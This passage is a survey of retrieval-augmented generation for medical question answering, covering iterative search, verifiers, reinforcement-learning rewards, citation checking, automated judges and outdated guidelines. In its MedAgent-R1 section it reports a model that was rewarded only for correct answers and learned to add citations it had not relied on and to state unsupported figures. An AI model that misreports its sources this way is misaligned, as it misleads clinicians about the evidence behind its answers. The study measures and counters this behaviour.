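On three sets of exam questions, Self-BioRAG scored 7.2 points higher on average than the best open model of up to 7 billion parameters at the time. Newer models soon overtook it. In a later comparison, a 13-billion-parameter version averaged 49.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.4% without retrieval. The design's first step is also a weak point, because a model that is confidently wrong may skip the search that could have corrected it.

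### Asking follow-up questions: i-MedRAG

Judging passages doesn't help if the search never found the right one. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin et al., 2024) therefore introduces i-MedRAG, which searches in several rounds. In each round, the model writes a few queries, and a conventional RAG system answers each one from retrieved passages. The model reads all the earlier queries and answers before it writes new ones, and after the last round it uses them to answer the original question.

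One exam question asks for the next diagnostic step for a 52-year-old woman who has had a low-grade fever and worsening abdominal cramps for a week. Her lower left abdomen is tender and her white cell count is raised. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose a stool test for the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* without retrieval, and a pelvic ultrasound with conventional RAG. With i-MedRAG, it reached the right answer in two rounds.

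1. In the first round, the model asked about the symptoms of *C. difficile* infection and the typical findings in diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. The answer to the second query listed local tenderness, fever and a raised white cell count, which fit the patient.
2. In the second round, the model asked what diverticulitis looks like on a CT scan and when it requires surgery. The first answer added that doctors often use the CT findings to tell diverticulitis from other conditions.

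The model then chose a CT scan. The query about surgery contributed nothing, and the model had to identify diverticulitis as a possible diagnosis before it could search for it. Another question, about a cancer drug that had damaged a patient's hearing, took GPT-3.5 four rounds because it first had to identify the drug as cisplatin.

On MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7% without retrieval, 66.5% with conventional RAG and 73.6% with i-MedRAG. GPT-3.5 scored 65.0%, 66.6% and 69.7% respectively. On the medical part of MMLU, where most questions need only one fact, i-MedRAG beat conventional RAG by 0.4 points with either model. Accuracy there levelled off or fell after one or two rounds.

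The developer fixes the number of rounds in advance, so an easy question gets as many searches as a hard one. The history also keeps the intermediate answers but not the passages they came from, so if one is wrong, the model has no text to check it against later.

### Verifying before answering: MedTrust-RAG

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, put a verifier between the search and the answer.

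1. The system retrieves 32 passages with BM25 and dense retrievers.
2. The verifier, a language model, writes a line of reasoning in which every statement cites a passage. If the passages are inadequate, it instead reports insufficient evidence and describes the gap.
3. If there is a gap, the system adds the description to the query and searches again, for at most three rounds.
4. A second model answers the question from the verified reasoning. If verification fails in every round, this model answers from parametric knowledge.

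Ning and colleagues trained the verifier with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The worse responses contained one of four errors: reasoning that the passages did not support, missing information, a refusal despite adequate evidence, or a citation to the wrong passage.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU.

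| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, plain prompt | 54.4 | 66.5 |
| No retrieval, step-by-step reasoning | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Conventional RAG | 61.0 | 69.9 |
| MedTrust-RAG | 64.1 | 72.6 |

Ning and colleagues emphasise MedTrust-RAG's gains over the best of the other retrieval methods they tested, which were 2.7 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen. Llama gained 9.7 points over the plain prompt, but step-by-step reasoning without retrieval provides more than half of that. It is therefore fairer to compare MedTrust-RAG with step-by-step reasoning alone, over which it gains 4.2 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. Conventional RAG adds about one point or less by the same comparison.

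Training the verifier improved accuracy more than allowing further searches did in all six comparisons. Limiting the system to one search lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model and test, while using an untrained verifier lowered it by 1.2 to 4.3 points.

Even after training, the verifier made many mistakes. On MedMCQA, its rate of refusing despite adequate evidence fell from 63.3% to 49.1%, and on MedQA, its rate of unsupported reasoning fell from 57.9% to 43.0%. Ning and colleagues measured these rates with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. They had also used this model to select training examples, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce outputs that the model scores well.

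The fallback in step 4 is also risky because the system answers from memory the questions for which it found the least evidence. Answering these questions can only help the accuracy score, but a doctor would want to know that the search had failed.

### The agentic loop

MedTrust-RAG always searches first and then verifies. An agentic system leaves more of these choices to the model. The system starts with a question, a limit on the number of searches and an empty set of evidence, then proceeds as follows.

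1. Decide whether the question needs a search. If it doesn't, answer it.
2. Write a query for the most important missing fact.
3. Read the retrieved passages and add the useful ones to the evidence.
4. Judge whether the evidence is sufficient to answer the question.
5. If it is, answer and cite the passages. If it is not and searches remain, describe the gap and return to step 2.
6. If no searches remain, abstain and state what is missing.

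Many systems omit step 6 or, like MedTrust-RAG, replace it with an answer from memory. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) makes step 4 explicit. In each round, its model outputs a 1 or 0 for whether the evidence is sufficient, a description of what is missing, and the next queries.

Describing what is missing matters because a question can have several parts. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) illustrates Google's system with a doctor who asks for a patient's discharge medications, dietary restrictions and any allergic reactions after knee surgery. The first search finds the medications and the diet. The sufficiency check then compares the passages and a draft answer with the request and identifies allergies as the missing part. A second search, for "rashes", finds the information in files that the first search missed.

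A real record might not mention a reaction. The system should then report that it found no mention of one, rather than that the patient had none.

### Training a model to search

A prompt can describe this loop, but small models carry it out poorly. Researchers therefore train them with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each training question, and each attempt is a complete sequence of reasoning, searches and an answer. A program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In the common method GRPO, the weight of attempt i depends on how its reward R compares with the others for the same question:

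$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), which trains a model for diagnosis, allows at most three searches per case, each returning three passages from a collection of 29.65 million. It leaves the retrieved text out of the training calculation because the model did not write it.

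When training rewards only the final answer, every step of an attempt gets the same credit. A correct answer therefore also reinforces any useless searches or unsupported claims made along the way.

### Right answers with poor evidence

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured how much damage this does. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked examples of searching and citing, then continued training with a reward based on either the answer alone or both the answer and the evidence.

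One example is a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. Both versions of the model correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The version rewarded only for answers ran one search, which returned a guideline, and then stated from memory that drugs of empagliflozin's type had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in such events, and the 38% reduction was in deaths from cardiovascular causes. The other version also searched for the trial and the drug label, and reported the figure correctly.

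The second reward pays for a right answer only when each claim's own citations support it:

$$R = g\cdot r_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{search}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{support}} - 0.1\cdot\frac{\text{searches}}{8}$$

Here r_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and r_search is the share of searches that returned something relevant. An entailment model scores how well the cited passages support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate g is 1 and r_support is the average score; otherwise, g is 0 and r_support is −0.5. The last term discourages needless searches, and its fraction cannot exceed 1.

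In the diabetes case, the first attempt had one relevant search and two claims without citations, so its reward would be 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.01, or about −0.06. The second had three relevant searches. If its claims all scored 0.9, its reward would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04, or about 1.61. If the reward depended only on the answer, both attempts would get 1.

The next table shows the results as percentages. A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or none of its cited passages supports it. For the last column, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with ones retrieved for other questions.

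| Training | Accuracy | Unsupported claims | Accuracy with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 61.3 |
| Then rewarded for the answer | 74.6 | 31.8 | 69.4 |
| Then rewarded for answer and evidence | 75.1 | 4.7 | 58.5 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its share of unsupported claims. That version's accuracy fell only about five points when its passages were irrelevant (last column), which suggests that the unsupported claims arose because it answered mostly from parametric knowledge and added citations it had not relied on. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because the accuracies with normal passages seem to come from the full test sets, and those with irrelevant passages from a sample of 800 questions.

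The effect on unsupported claims is better established. GPT-5.5 judged the claims and agreed with physicians on 91% of a sample of 300. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. The gate contributed to the effect, since 12.8% of claims were unsupported when it was removed and the other terms were kept. On 1,000 patient conversations, rewarding the evidence also raised a safety score from 51.3 to 64.5 out of 100, whereas rewarding only the answer barely changed it.

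However, a failed search does more harm to a model that relies more on evidence. When given irrelevant passages, the version trained to use evidence scored 11 points below the version rewarded only for answers. Kim and colleagues' audit showed that failed searches are common, so a model that relies on evidence needs a good retriever or the ability to abstain.

Other rewards are based on the quality of the sources or on individual steps. *Med-R³* (2025) grades each retrieved document on a six-level scale of medical evidence and also rewards the model for using what it retrieved. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores each step against a checklist based on evidence-based medicine, which covers whether the model poses a clear question, finds relevant evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the decision. On a test question about a 12-year-old with leprosy and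 four skin patches, a model without this training picked the three-drug regimen for more extensive disease, while the trained model used the retrieved threshold of six patches.

### How much search agents gain

FaithMed has one of the few comparisons that include both a no-retrieval baseline and conventional RAG. The table shows average accuracy (%) across seven medical tests.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
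|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| Conventional RAG | 40.3 | 50.1 |
| Agentic search, prompt only | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Agentic search, rewarded for the answer | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Agentic search, rewarded for answer and steps | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Without training, the smaller model did better with conventional RAG than when it ran its own searches. After training with both rewards, the larger model scored about 11 points higher than with no retrieval or with conventional RAG. The step rewards contributed 4.7 of those points, but more than half of that gain came from one test of medical calculations. On a health test from outside the training data, the step rewards lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 63.5%.

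Some of the gain also comes from practice on exam questions, regardless of what the model retrieves. The version that Chen and colleagues rewarded only for its answers still scored 67.8% when every search returned nothing, while the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.4% with conventional RAG. A fair test of searching would need the same model trained on the same questions without search, and neither study's main comparison includes such a model.

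Gains from agentic systems with several cooperating models are harder to interpret. *DEEPMED Search* (2026) reports a gain of about 9% over conventional RAG on PubMedQA with Qwen3-8B. PubMedQA questions come from particular abstracts, so finding the right paper matters more there than on most medical exams.

### When the evidence is not enough

Passages can be relevant without containing the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. One of their test questions is how many food allergens US labels must list. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023. A passage on the dangers of food allergies would be relevant but insufficient.

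A sufficiency check detects missing evidence but not outdated or false evidence, because the definition of sufficiency does not require the answer to be right. For example, a page from 2022 that lists eight allergens would count as sufficient. The check does not require the right answer, so a system can use it on live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

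Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, but on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Fewer abstentions help when the passages contain the answer, but the models often answered wrongly when the passages did not contain it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Questions for which a search finds too little may be harder than average, which could explain part of that rise.

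The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, so always abstaining in these cases would lose many correct answers. The models mostly relied on parametric knowledge, but sometimes guessed correctly or combined that knowledge with a partial clue. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the answering model's stated confidence. The system abstains when the predicted risk is too high.

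Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it abstains on the 20 riskiest, 5 of which it would have got right, it gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%. A hospital could set a strict threshold and accept fewer answers. Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to about 10% compared with using confidence alone, though it made no difference for Gemma on one difficult set. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

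These tests used general questions and models from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current medical systems. The accuracy scores for the medical search agents can't be used instead, because an abstention counts as a wrong answer in those scores.

### Calls, seconds and money

Each extra round takes time and computation. With two rounds of two queries, as in the diverticulitis case, i-MedRAG runs the model seven times and searches four times, whereas conventional RAG does each once. Chen and colleagues timed several systems on the same graphics processor.

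| System | Searches per question | Tokens written | Seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conventional RAG | 1.0 | 485 | 4.5 | 59.4% |
| MedAgent-R1 | 2.8 | 923 | 8.1 | 75.1% |

They consider eight seconds acceptable for supporting clinical decisions. Training took another 55 hours on eight processors, which a developer pays for once.

Larger research tasks need many more steps. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reports costs for three agents that answered 100 difficult general questions from a collection of 1,545 documents. The agents averaged 15 to 27 tool calls per question, and each cost $2.43 to $5.13 in total, or roughly 2 to 5 cents per question. The agent with the fewest calls was the most expensive, so the number of searches is a poor guide to cost. *MedProbeBench* (2026) found that agents built for long research tasks were best at drafting entire medical guidelines,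 but they cost substantially more and took longer than models with ordinary search.

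## Citations and checks of the answer against its sources

A reader can check an answer only by tracing its statements to their sources, regardless of how the system retrieved its passages. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. At most, a list of references at the end of an answer shows that the sources exist.

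### How citations get into an answer

In most RAG systems, the model writes the citations along with the answer. The prompt labels each passage with an identifier and includes an instruction to put the identifiers of supporting passages after each sentence. The model generates these identifiers like any other text, so it can attach the wrong one. Software can reject identifiers that match no retrieved passage, which stops invented references but does not catch a real passage cited for a claim it does not support.

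A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, as two of the designs in *Dal@TREC25* (Arora, Jaiswal and colleagues) do.

1. A model answers the question from parametric knowledge.
2. For each sentence, a model writes a query that restates the claim in technical terms. In their example, "extra teeth" becomes "supernumerary teeth".
3. A dense retriever returns 30 PubMed abstracts.
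4. Another model labels each abstract as supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant, and up to three supporting ones become the sentence's citations.

The model wrote the answer before the search, so the answer is not based on any of these papers. The search also looks only for papers that support the answer's claims, so if nine papers contradict a claim and one supports it, the reader sees only the supporting paper.

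Quotes make a citation easier to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests models that back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. The evaluation first checks that each quote occurs in the source, which only requires comparing characters. A language model then judges whether the quote supports the claim.

Even a good quote may support only part of a sentence. For example, "Metformin lowers blood sugar and rarely causes hypoglycaemia" makes two claims, and a citation may support only one. Stricter checks therefore split the answer into single claims, compare each with retrieved passages, and label it as supported, contradicted or undecided.

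### Measuring support

Three measures describe how well an answer is tied to its sources.

- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.
- Citation recall is the share of claims with at least one supporting citation.
- The share of supported claims counts every claim that some retrieved passage supports, whether or not the answer cites that passage.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's new peanut allergy. The system retrieves a leaflet on allergic reactions (A), a study of how common the allergy is (B) and a 2022 page on food labels (C). Its answer makes five claims.

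| Claim | Cites | Cited passage supports it | Any passage supports it | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Epinephrine is the first treatment for a severe reaction | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Reactions usually begin within two hours of eating | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. An antihistamine cannot replace epinephrine | – | – | Yes (A) | Yes |
| 4. Some children outgrow the allergy | B | No | No | Yes |
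| 5. US labels must list eight major allergens | C | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 75%. Only three of the five claims (1, 2 and 5) have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 60%. The sources support four of the five claims (80%), and four are true, but a check against the sources would flag claim 4, which is true, and pass claim 5, which went out of date in 2023.

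Studies use these names inconsistently. In *Verifiable by Construction*, "citation coverage" is the share of claim sentences that have any citation, which would be 80% here. In the BioGen task described below, a sentence counts toward citation coverage only if its citation supports it, which would give 60%.

### Real, faulty and invented references

Retrieval makes the references a model gives far more likely to exist. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 to answer 100 questions from a public eye health forum and include references. It answered each question once from memory and once with the ten most relevant results from a collection of about 70,000 ophthalmology documents. They then looked up the first three references in each answer.

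| Reference | Without retrieval (252) | With retrieval (277) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 54.5% |
| Real, with minor errors in the details | 34.1% | 26.7% |
| Invented | 45.3% | 18.8% |

With retrieval, the model gave 277 references, and only 173 of them were among the retrieved documents. The model must have supplied the other 104 itself. Since 52 references did not exist, it invented about half of those 104, close to the 45% it invented without retrieval. Retrieval seems to have helped by replacing remembered references with real documents, but it did not make the model less likely to invent the rest.

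Ten medical students and doctors rated the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which had used retrieval. With retrieval, the average rating for how well the evidence supported the answer rose from 1.85 to 2.49, but accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23 (p = 0.03). Completeness fell from 3.47 to 3.27, which could be due to chance. Gilson and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to irrelevant documents.

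Models newer than GPT-3.5 still invent references, as Kim and colleagues' audit found for GPT-4o. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, reviewers checked model-written updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. The drafts by a GPT model included 12 studies that do not exist and reported the wrong data from a study in 15 places.

A real reference may still fail to support the sentence it follows. SourceCheckup, a Stanford tool, tests whether a model's medical references are valid and whether they support the individual statements in its answer. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an account of the early results, 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with retrieval had no support in the sources it cited. Working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer from any kind of model, with or without retrieval.

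### BioGen: scoring every sentence's citations

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) runs shared tests that research teams use to compare their search systems. Its BioGen task scores biomedical answers by whether the cited papers support each sentence. The newest results are in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026). Systems answered 30 questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, such as which tests can confirm a urinary tract infection. Each answer could have up to 250 words, and each sentence could cite up to three abstracts from a set of 26.8 million in PubMed.

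A run is one system's full set of answers. Experts finished judging 17 runs, and an automated judge built on Llama 3.3 scored the same runs. The table gives the results for five of them in per cent.

| Run | Acceptable answers | Sentences with a supporting citation | Citations that support, by experts | Citations that support, by automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 98.2 |
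| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100 | 73.8 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| hltbio-gpt5 | 100 | 74.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| GEHC | 80 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 94.4 |
| uniud, dense retrieval, Llama 8B | 93.3 | 30.8 | 22.6 | 41.1 |

An answer counted as acceptable if it at least partly answered the question, so an acceptable answer could still have poor citations. In the last run, 93% of answers were acceptable, but fewer than a quarter of the citations supported their sentences. The two Amsterdam runs show why both citation measures are needed, because the larger model supported more of its sentences with citations but the smaller one made fewer wrong citations. Completeness was low in every run. When the researchers grouped the necessary statements from all the runs into ten topics per question, no run covered more than 45% of them on average.

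A second BioGen task gives systems a finished answer and asks them to find papers that support or contradict each sentence. A contradicting paper would expose the problem with claim 5 in the peanut example, where the cited page accurately states an old rule. Even the best system at finding contradicting papers, the organisers' own simple baseline, reached a precision of only 8.3%, though the experts judged just 244 abstracts for this task.

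In the six BioGen runs where Arora and colleagues retrieved papers before writing, the automated judge accepted 93% to 98% of citations, compared with 82% and 84% in the two runs that added citations afterwards. The order may not explain the difference, because the runs that retrieved first also combined BM25 with dense retrieval and reranked the results, while the others used dense retrieval alone.

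In three of those six runs, a model checked each citation, and these runs did little better than the other three. The check mattered more in *VeriCite* (2025), a study of general questions. Removing it lowered a combined score for citation precision and recall from 77.7 to 68.9, while the accuracy of the answers stayed at 41.6%.

### What automated judges get wrong

Expert judgments are slow and expensive, so most studies use a language model to decide whether a passage supports a claim. In BioGen, the automated judge accepted far too many citations. Averaged over the 17 runs, it rated 89% of citations as supporting their sentences, compared with 63% for experts.

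The automated judge identified the weakest run but barely distinguished between the others. It gave 12 of the 17 runs support rates between 92% and 98%, while the experts' rates for those 12 ranged from 52% to 92%. Subtracting a fixed amount from every automated score would not correct this mismatch, which also casts doubt on the high scores of runs that no expert judged, such as the 98.77% citation coverage reported in *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026).

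*BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) tested the method behind this judge on an earlier set of expert-labelled answers. The best model reached an F1 score of 77 to 79 out of 100, which combines the share of its "supported" labels that were right with the share of supported citations it found. Further training barely helped. The ranking of 30 systems by automated citation labels correlated only weakly with the experts' ranking. Rankings by automated completeness scores matched the experts' much better, with a correlation of up to 0.91. Deciding whether an answer mentions a listed fact is apparently easier than deciding whether an abstract supports a sentence.

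Judges can also be too strict. Chen and colleagues had two physicians check GPT-5.5's verdicts, and most disagreements concerned claims that require one step of medical inference. One claim was that a patient with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) of 72 needs no dose adjustment, but the passage stated only that the drug is not recommended below 30. The physicians accepted 82% of such claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter reading is defensible in the eGFR example because the passage does not rule out a reduced dose at values above 30. The physicians may have been drawing on what they already knew.

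How often two judges agree depends heavily on the questions. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) compares the labels that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave to the same pairs of claims and passages. They agreed on 96.2% of pairs from PubMedQA, which uses research questions, but on only 32.1% from MedRedQA, which uses patients' questions from Reddit. A judge validated on research questions may therefore be unreliable on questions from patients.

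Other errors come from how the check is set up. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4o mini both wrote the answers and scored their faithfulness. The study lists this as a limitation, since a model may miss the kind of mistake it makes itself. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that judges also give too much credit to a further report from a trial they have already seen, although it adds no independent patients.

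### Rewriting the claims that fail

Besides scoring answers, automated checks can find and correct false claims before the user sees them, as in atomic fact-checking. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for cancer guidelines, using GPT-4o at every step.

1. Write an answer with conventional RAG.
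2. Split it into single claims, typically about seven.
3. Retrieve seven new passages for each claim and label the claim true or false. The user's question also counts as evidence, so that details about the patient do not fail for lack of a source.
4. Rewrite the false claims and check them again, up to three times.
5. Rewrite the whole answer with the corrected claims.

Medically trained reviewers checked the results on four sets of questions. The developers had used the first set to tune the system.

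| | Prostate cancer (50) | Prostate and breast cancer (60) | Real hospital cases (40) | Neurology (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims detected | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that were false | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

On new questions, the system missed about half of the false claims, but the claims it flagged were usually false. It helped most with the hospital cases, which came from meetings where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment. No guideline passage answers such a case directly, so the first draft had more errors to correct.

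The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the paper's summary comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions, 38% on the second set and 25% in the hospital cases. Hallucinations made up only 1% to 2% of the 400 to 500 claims in each set, so each rate is based on only a handful of hallucinations.

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer is simpler than fact checking and sometimes works as well. On AMEGA, a test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, self-criticism raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 28.3, while fact checking raised it to 26.5. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, fact checking raised the score by 4.4 and self-criticism by only 0.8. Unlike self-criticism, fact checking also shows which guideline passage supports each claim, but it uses about ten times as many tokens as writing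 the first answer. GPT-4o scored the AMEGA answers, so the results may share the weaknesses of other automated judgments.

### Checking the checker

A false alarm matters more when the system acts on it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited every claim flagged in the first pass of a system that rewrites the claims it flags. They wrote 160 questions, most based on published patient cases, about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). GPT-5.4 answered from memory so that its errors would appear naturally. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini then compared each claim with five guideline passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims marked as contradicted. Four retrieval set-ups and three repeats produced 1,920 final answers.

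The checker flagged 606 claims.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A study that relied on the checker would therefore have reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. Most of the real ones were slight distortions of the source, such as a changed numerical threshold or "should be considered" turned into "is recommended". Giving each recommendation its own passage and searching only the relevant section of the right guideline raised the checker's precision slightly, from 44.7% to 50.6%.

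The checker was also inconsistent. The flagged claims contained 59 distinct hallucinations, of which a single run caught only 36% to 41% and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two US cents, so repeating the check is a cheap improvement.

False alarms led to new errors because the rewriting model had to change claims that were already correct. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker wrongly flagged, 15 became false after rewriting. The final answers contained 49 errors among the flagged claims, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

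Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, and conclude that the system cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold. The count covers only errors in claims that the checker still flagged at the end. To estimate what the checker had missed, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts and found five wrong. One gave 175 beats per minute as a threshold that the guideline sets at 170. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 false claims, or nearly one for every four answers, so the share of answers with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

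A second checker helps find these misses. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge a sample of the claims the first checker had accepted, using the same passages. The physician found errors in 3 of the 11 claims GPT-5.4 disputed, but in only 2 of the 89 it accepted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital with limited review time should start with the claims on which two models disagree. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 correct claims that the first checker had flagged.

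## Keeping up with new and changed medical knowledge

Checking an answer against its sources doesn't help when the sources are out of date. Some medical facts are new, such as a drug approval after a model's knowledge cutoff. Others replace an older version, as when a guideline reverses a recommendation. Retrieval handles new facts fairly well but is much less reliable for changed ones.

### New facts and changed facts

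Without retrieval, a model can only abstain or guess when asked about a drug approved after its training cutoff. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Wu, Wu and Zou in which language models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Retrieving a new drug's label or a trial report can supply the missing facts, and there is no older version of those facts to contradict them.

A changed recommendation is harder to handle than a new one because the model learned the old version in training, perhaps from hundreds of documents. The collection often still contains the old version too, in the original guideline and in the reviews and textbooks that repeated it, while the new version may appear in only one document.

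If a new drug becomes the preferred treatment for a disease, a model that retrieves its label can describe the drug correctly and still recommend the older treatment first.

### One revised guideline, step by step

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real reversal in clinical guidance. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline on advanced bladder cancer advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients whose cancer had spread. It noted a 27% response rate in previously treated patients and the drug's accelerated approval in the United States. The drug then lost its US approval for this cancer, and the 2025 edition dropped the recommendation, though it still describes the drug's history.

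Suppose a doctor asks whether the drug is an option for a patient whose cancer has progressed after chemotherapy and immunotherapy. To answer correctly, a retrieval system has to handle the revision at each step.

1. Add the new edition. Developers split the 2025 guideline into passages and label each with the organisation, the topic and the year.
2. Link the editions. A person or a program records that the 2025 edition replaces the 2024 one.
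3. Retire or date the old edition. Developers mark every passage from 2024 as superseded. Deleting these passages is simpler, but then the system can't answer questions about what the guideline recommended when a doctor treated a patient in 2024.
4. Rank. For a question about current care, the retriever searches only current passages. Without this filter, the 2024 passage could easily rank first, because it names the drug and recommends it for this kind of patient.
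5. Generate. The model receives the passages with their dates and has to conclude that the guideline no longer recommends the drug.

Withdrawn recommendations are especially hard to handle because a guideline's new edition may omit them without comment, so the retriever has nothing to return that contradicts the old edition. Developers could add a dated note to the collection that records each such removal.

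Ranking recent documents higher is a weaker remedy than linking editions, because a review published in 2026 may repeat the advice from 2024, while a guideline from 2015 may still be in force.

Linking successive editions of a guideline can be difficult because a document with a later date, a similar title or a shared organisation may instead be a summary, a commentary, a second publication of the same edition or a guideline on a neighbouring topic. To build a test set, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, therefore required positive evidence beyond these signs that the later document updated or replaced the earlier one.

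Searching for similar documents is not enough to find all the earlier editions of a medical guideline. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier editions in PubMed's lists of similar articles. For 1,505 of 1,586 guidelines, the list missed at least one earlier edition that they had found by other means.

### What models remember without retrieval

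Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for outdated knowledge using systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question. The reviews came from Cochrane, which updates many of them as evidence accumulates. By January 2024, Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and changed its verdict on 512 of them. In 2011, for example, it found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2019 it concluded that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

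Eight models classified each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or lacking sufficient evidence. They gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the 512 questions, but random guessing among the three verdicts would also match the outdated one about a third of the time. Their F1 scores against the current verdicts ranged from 26.0 to 35.3, and random guessing would score about 33. These results show that the models had not learned the current verdicts, but they are weak evidence that the models had learned the old ones.

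Other findings in the study are more convincing. The models often mentioned old reviews when explaining their wrong answers. On a larger set of 16,501 Cochrane questions, five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training data ran until 2023, so the cutoff can explain only the end of this decline.

Older reviews have had more time to spread across the web. Vladika and colleagues searched the open training data of the model OLMo 2 for the title of every review and found that the number of mentions fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models learn a fact better when more training documents contain it.

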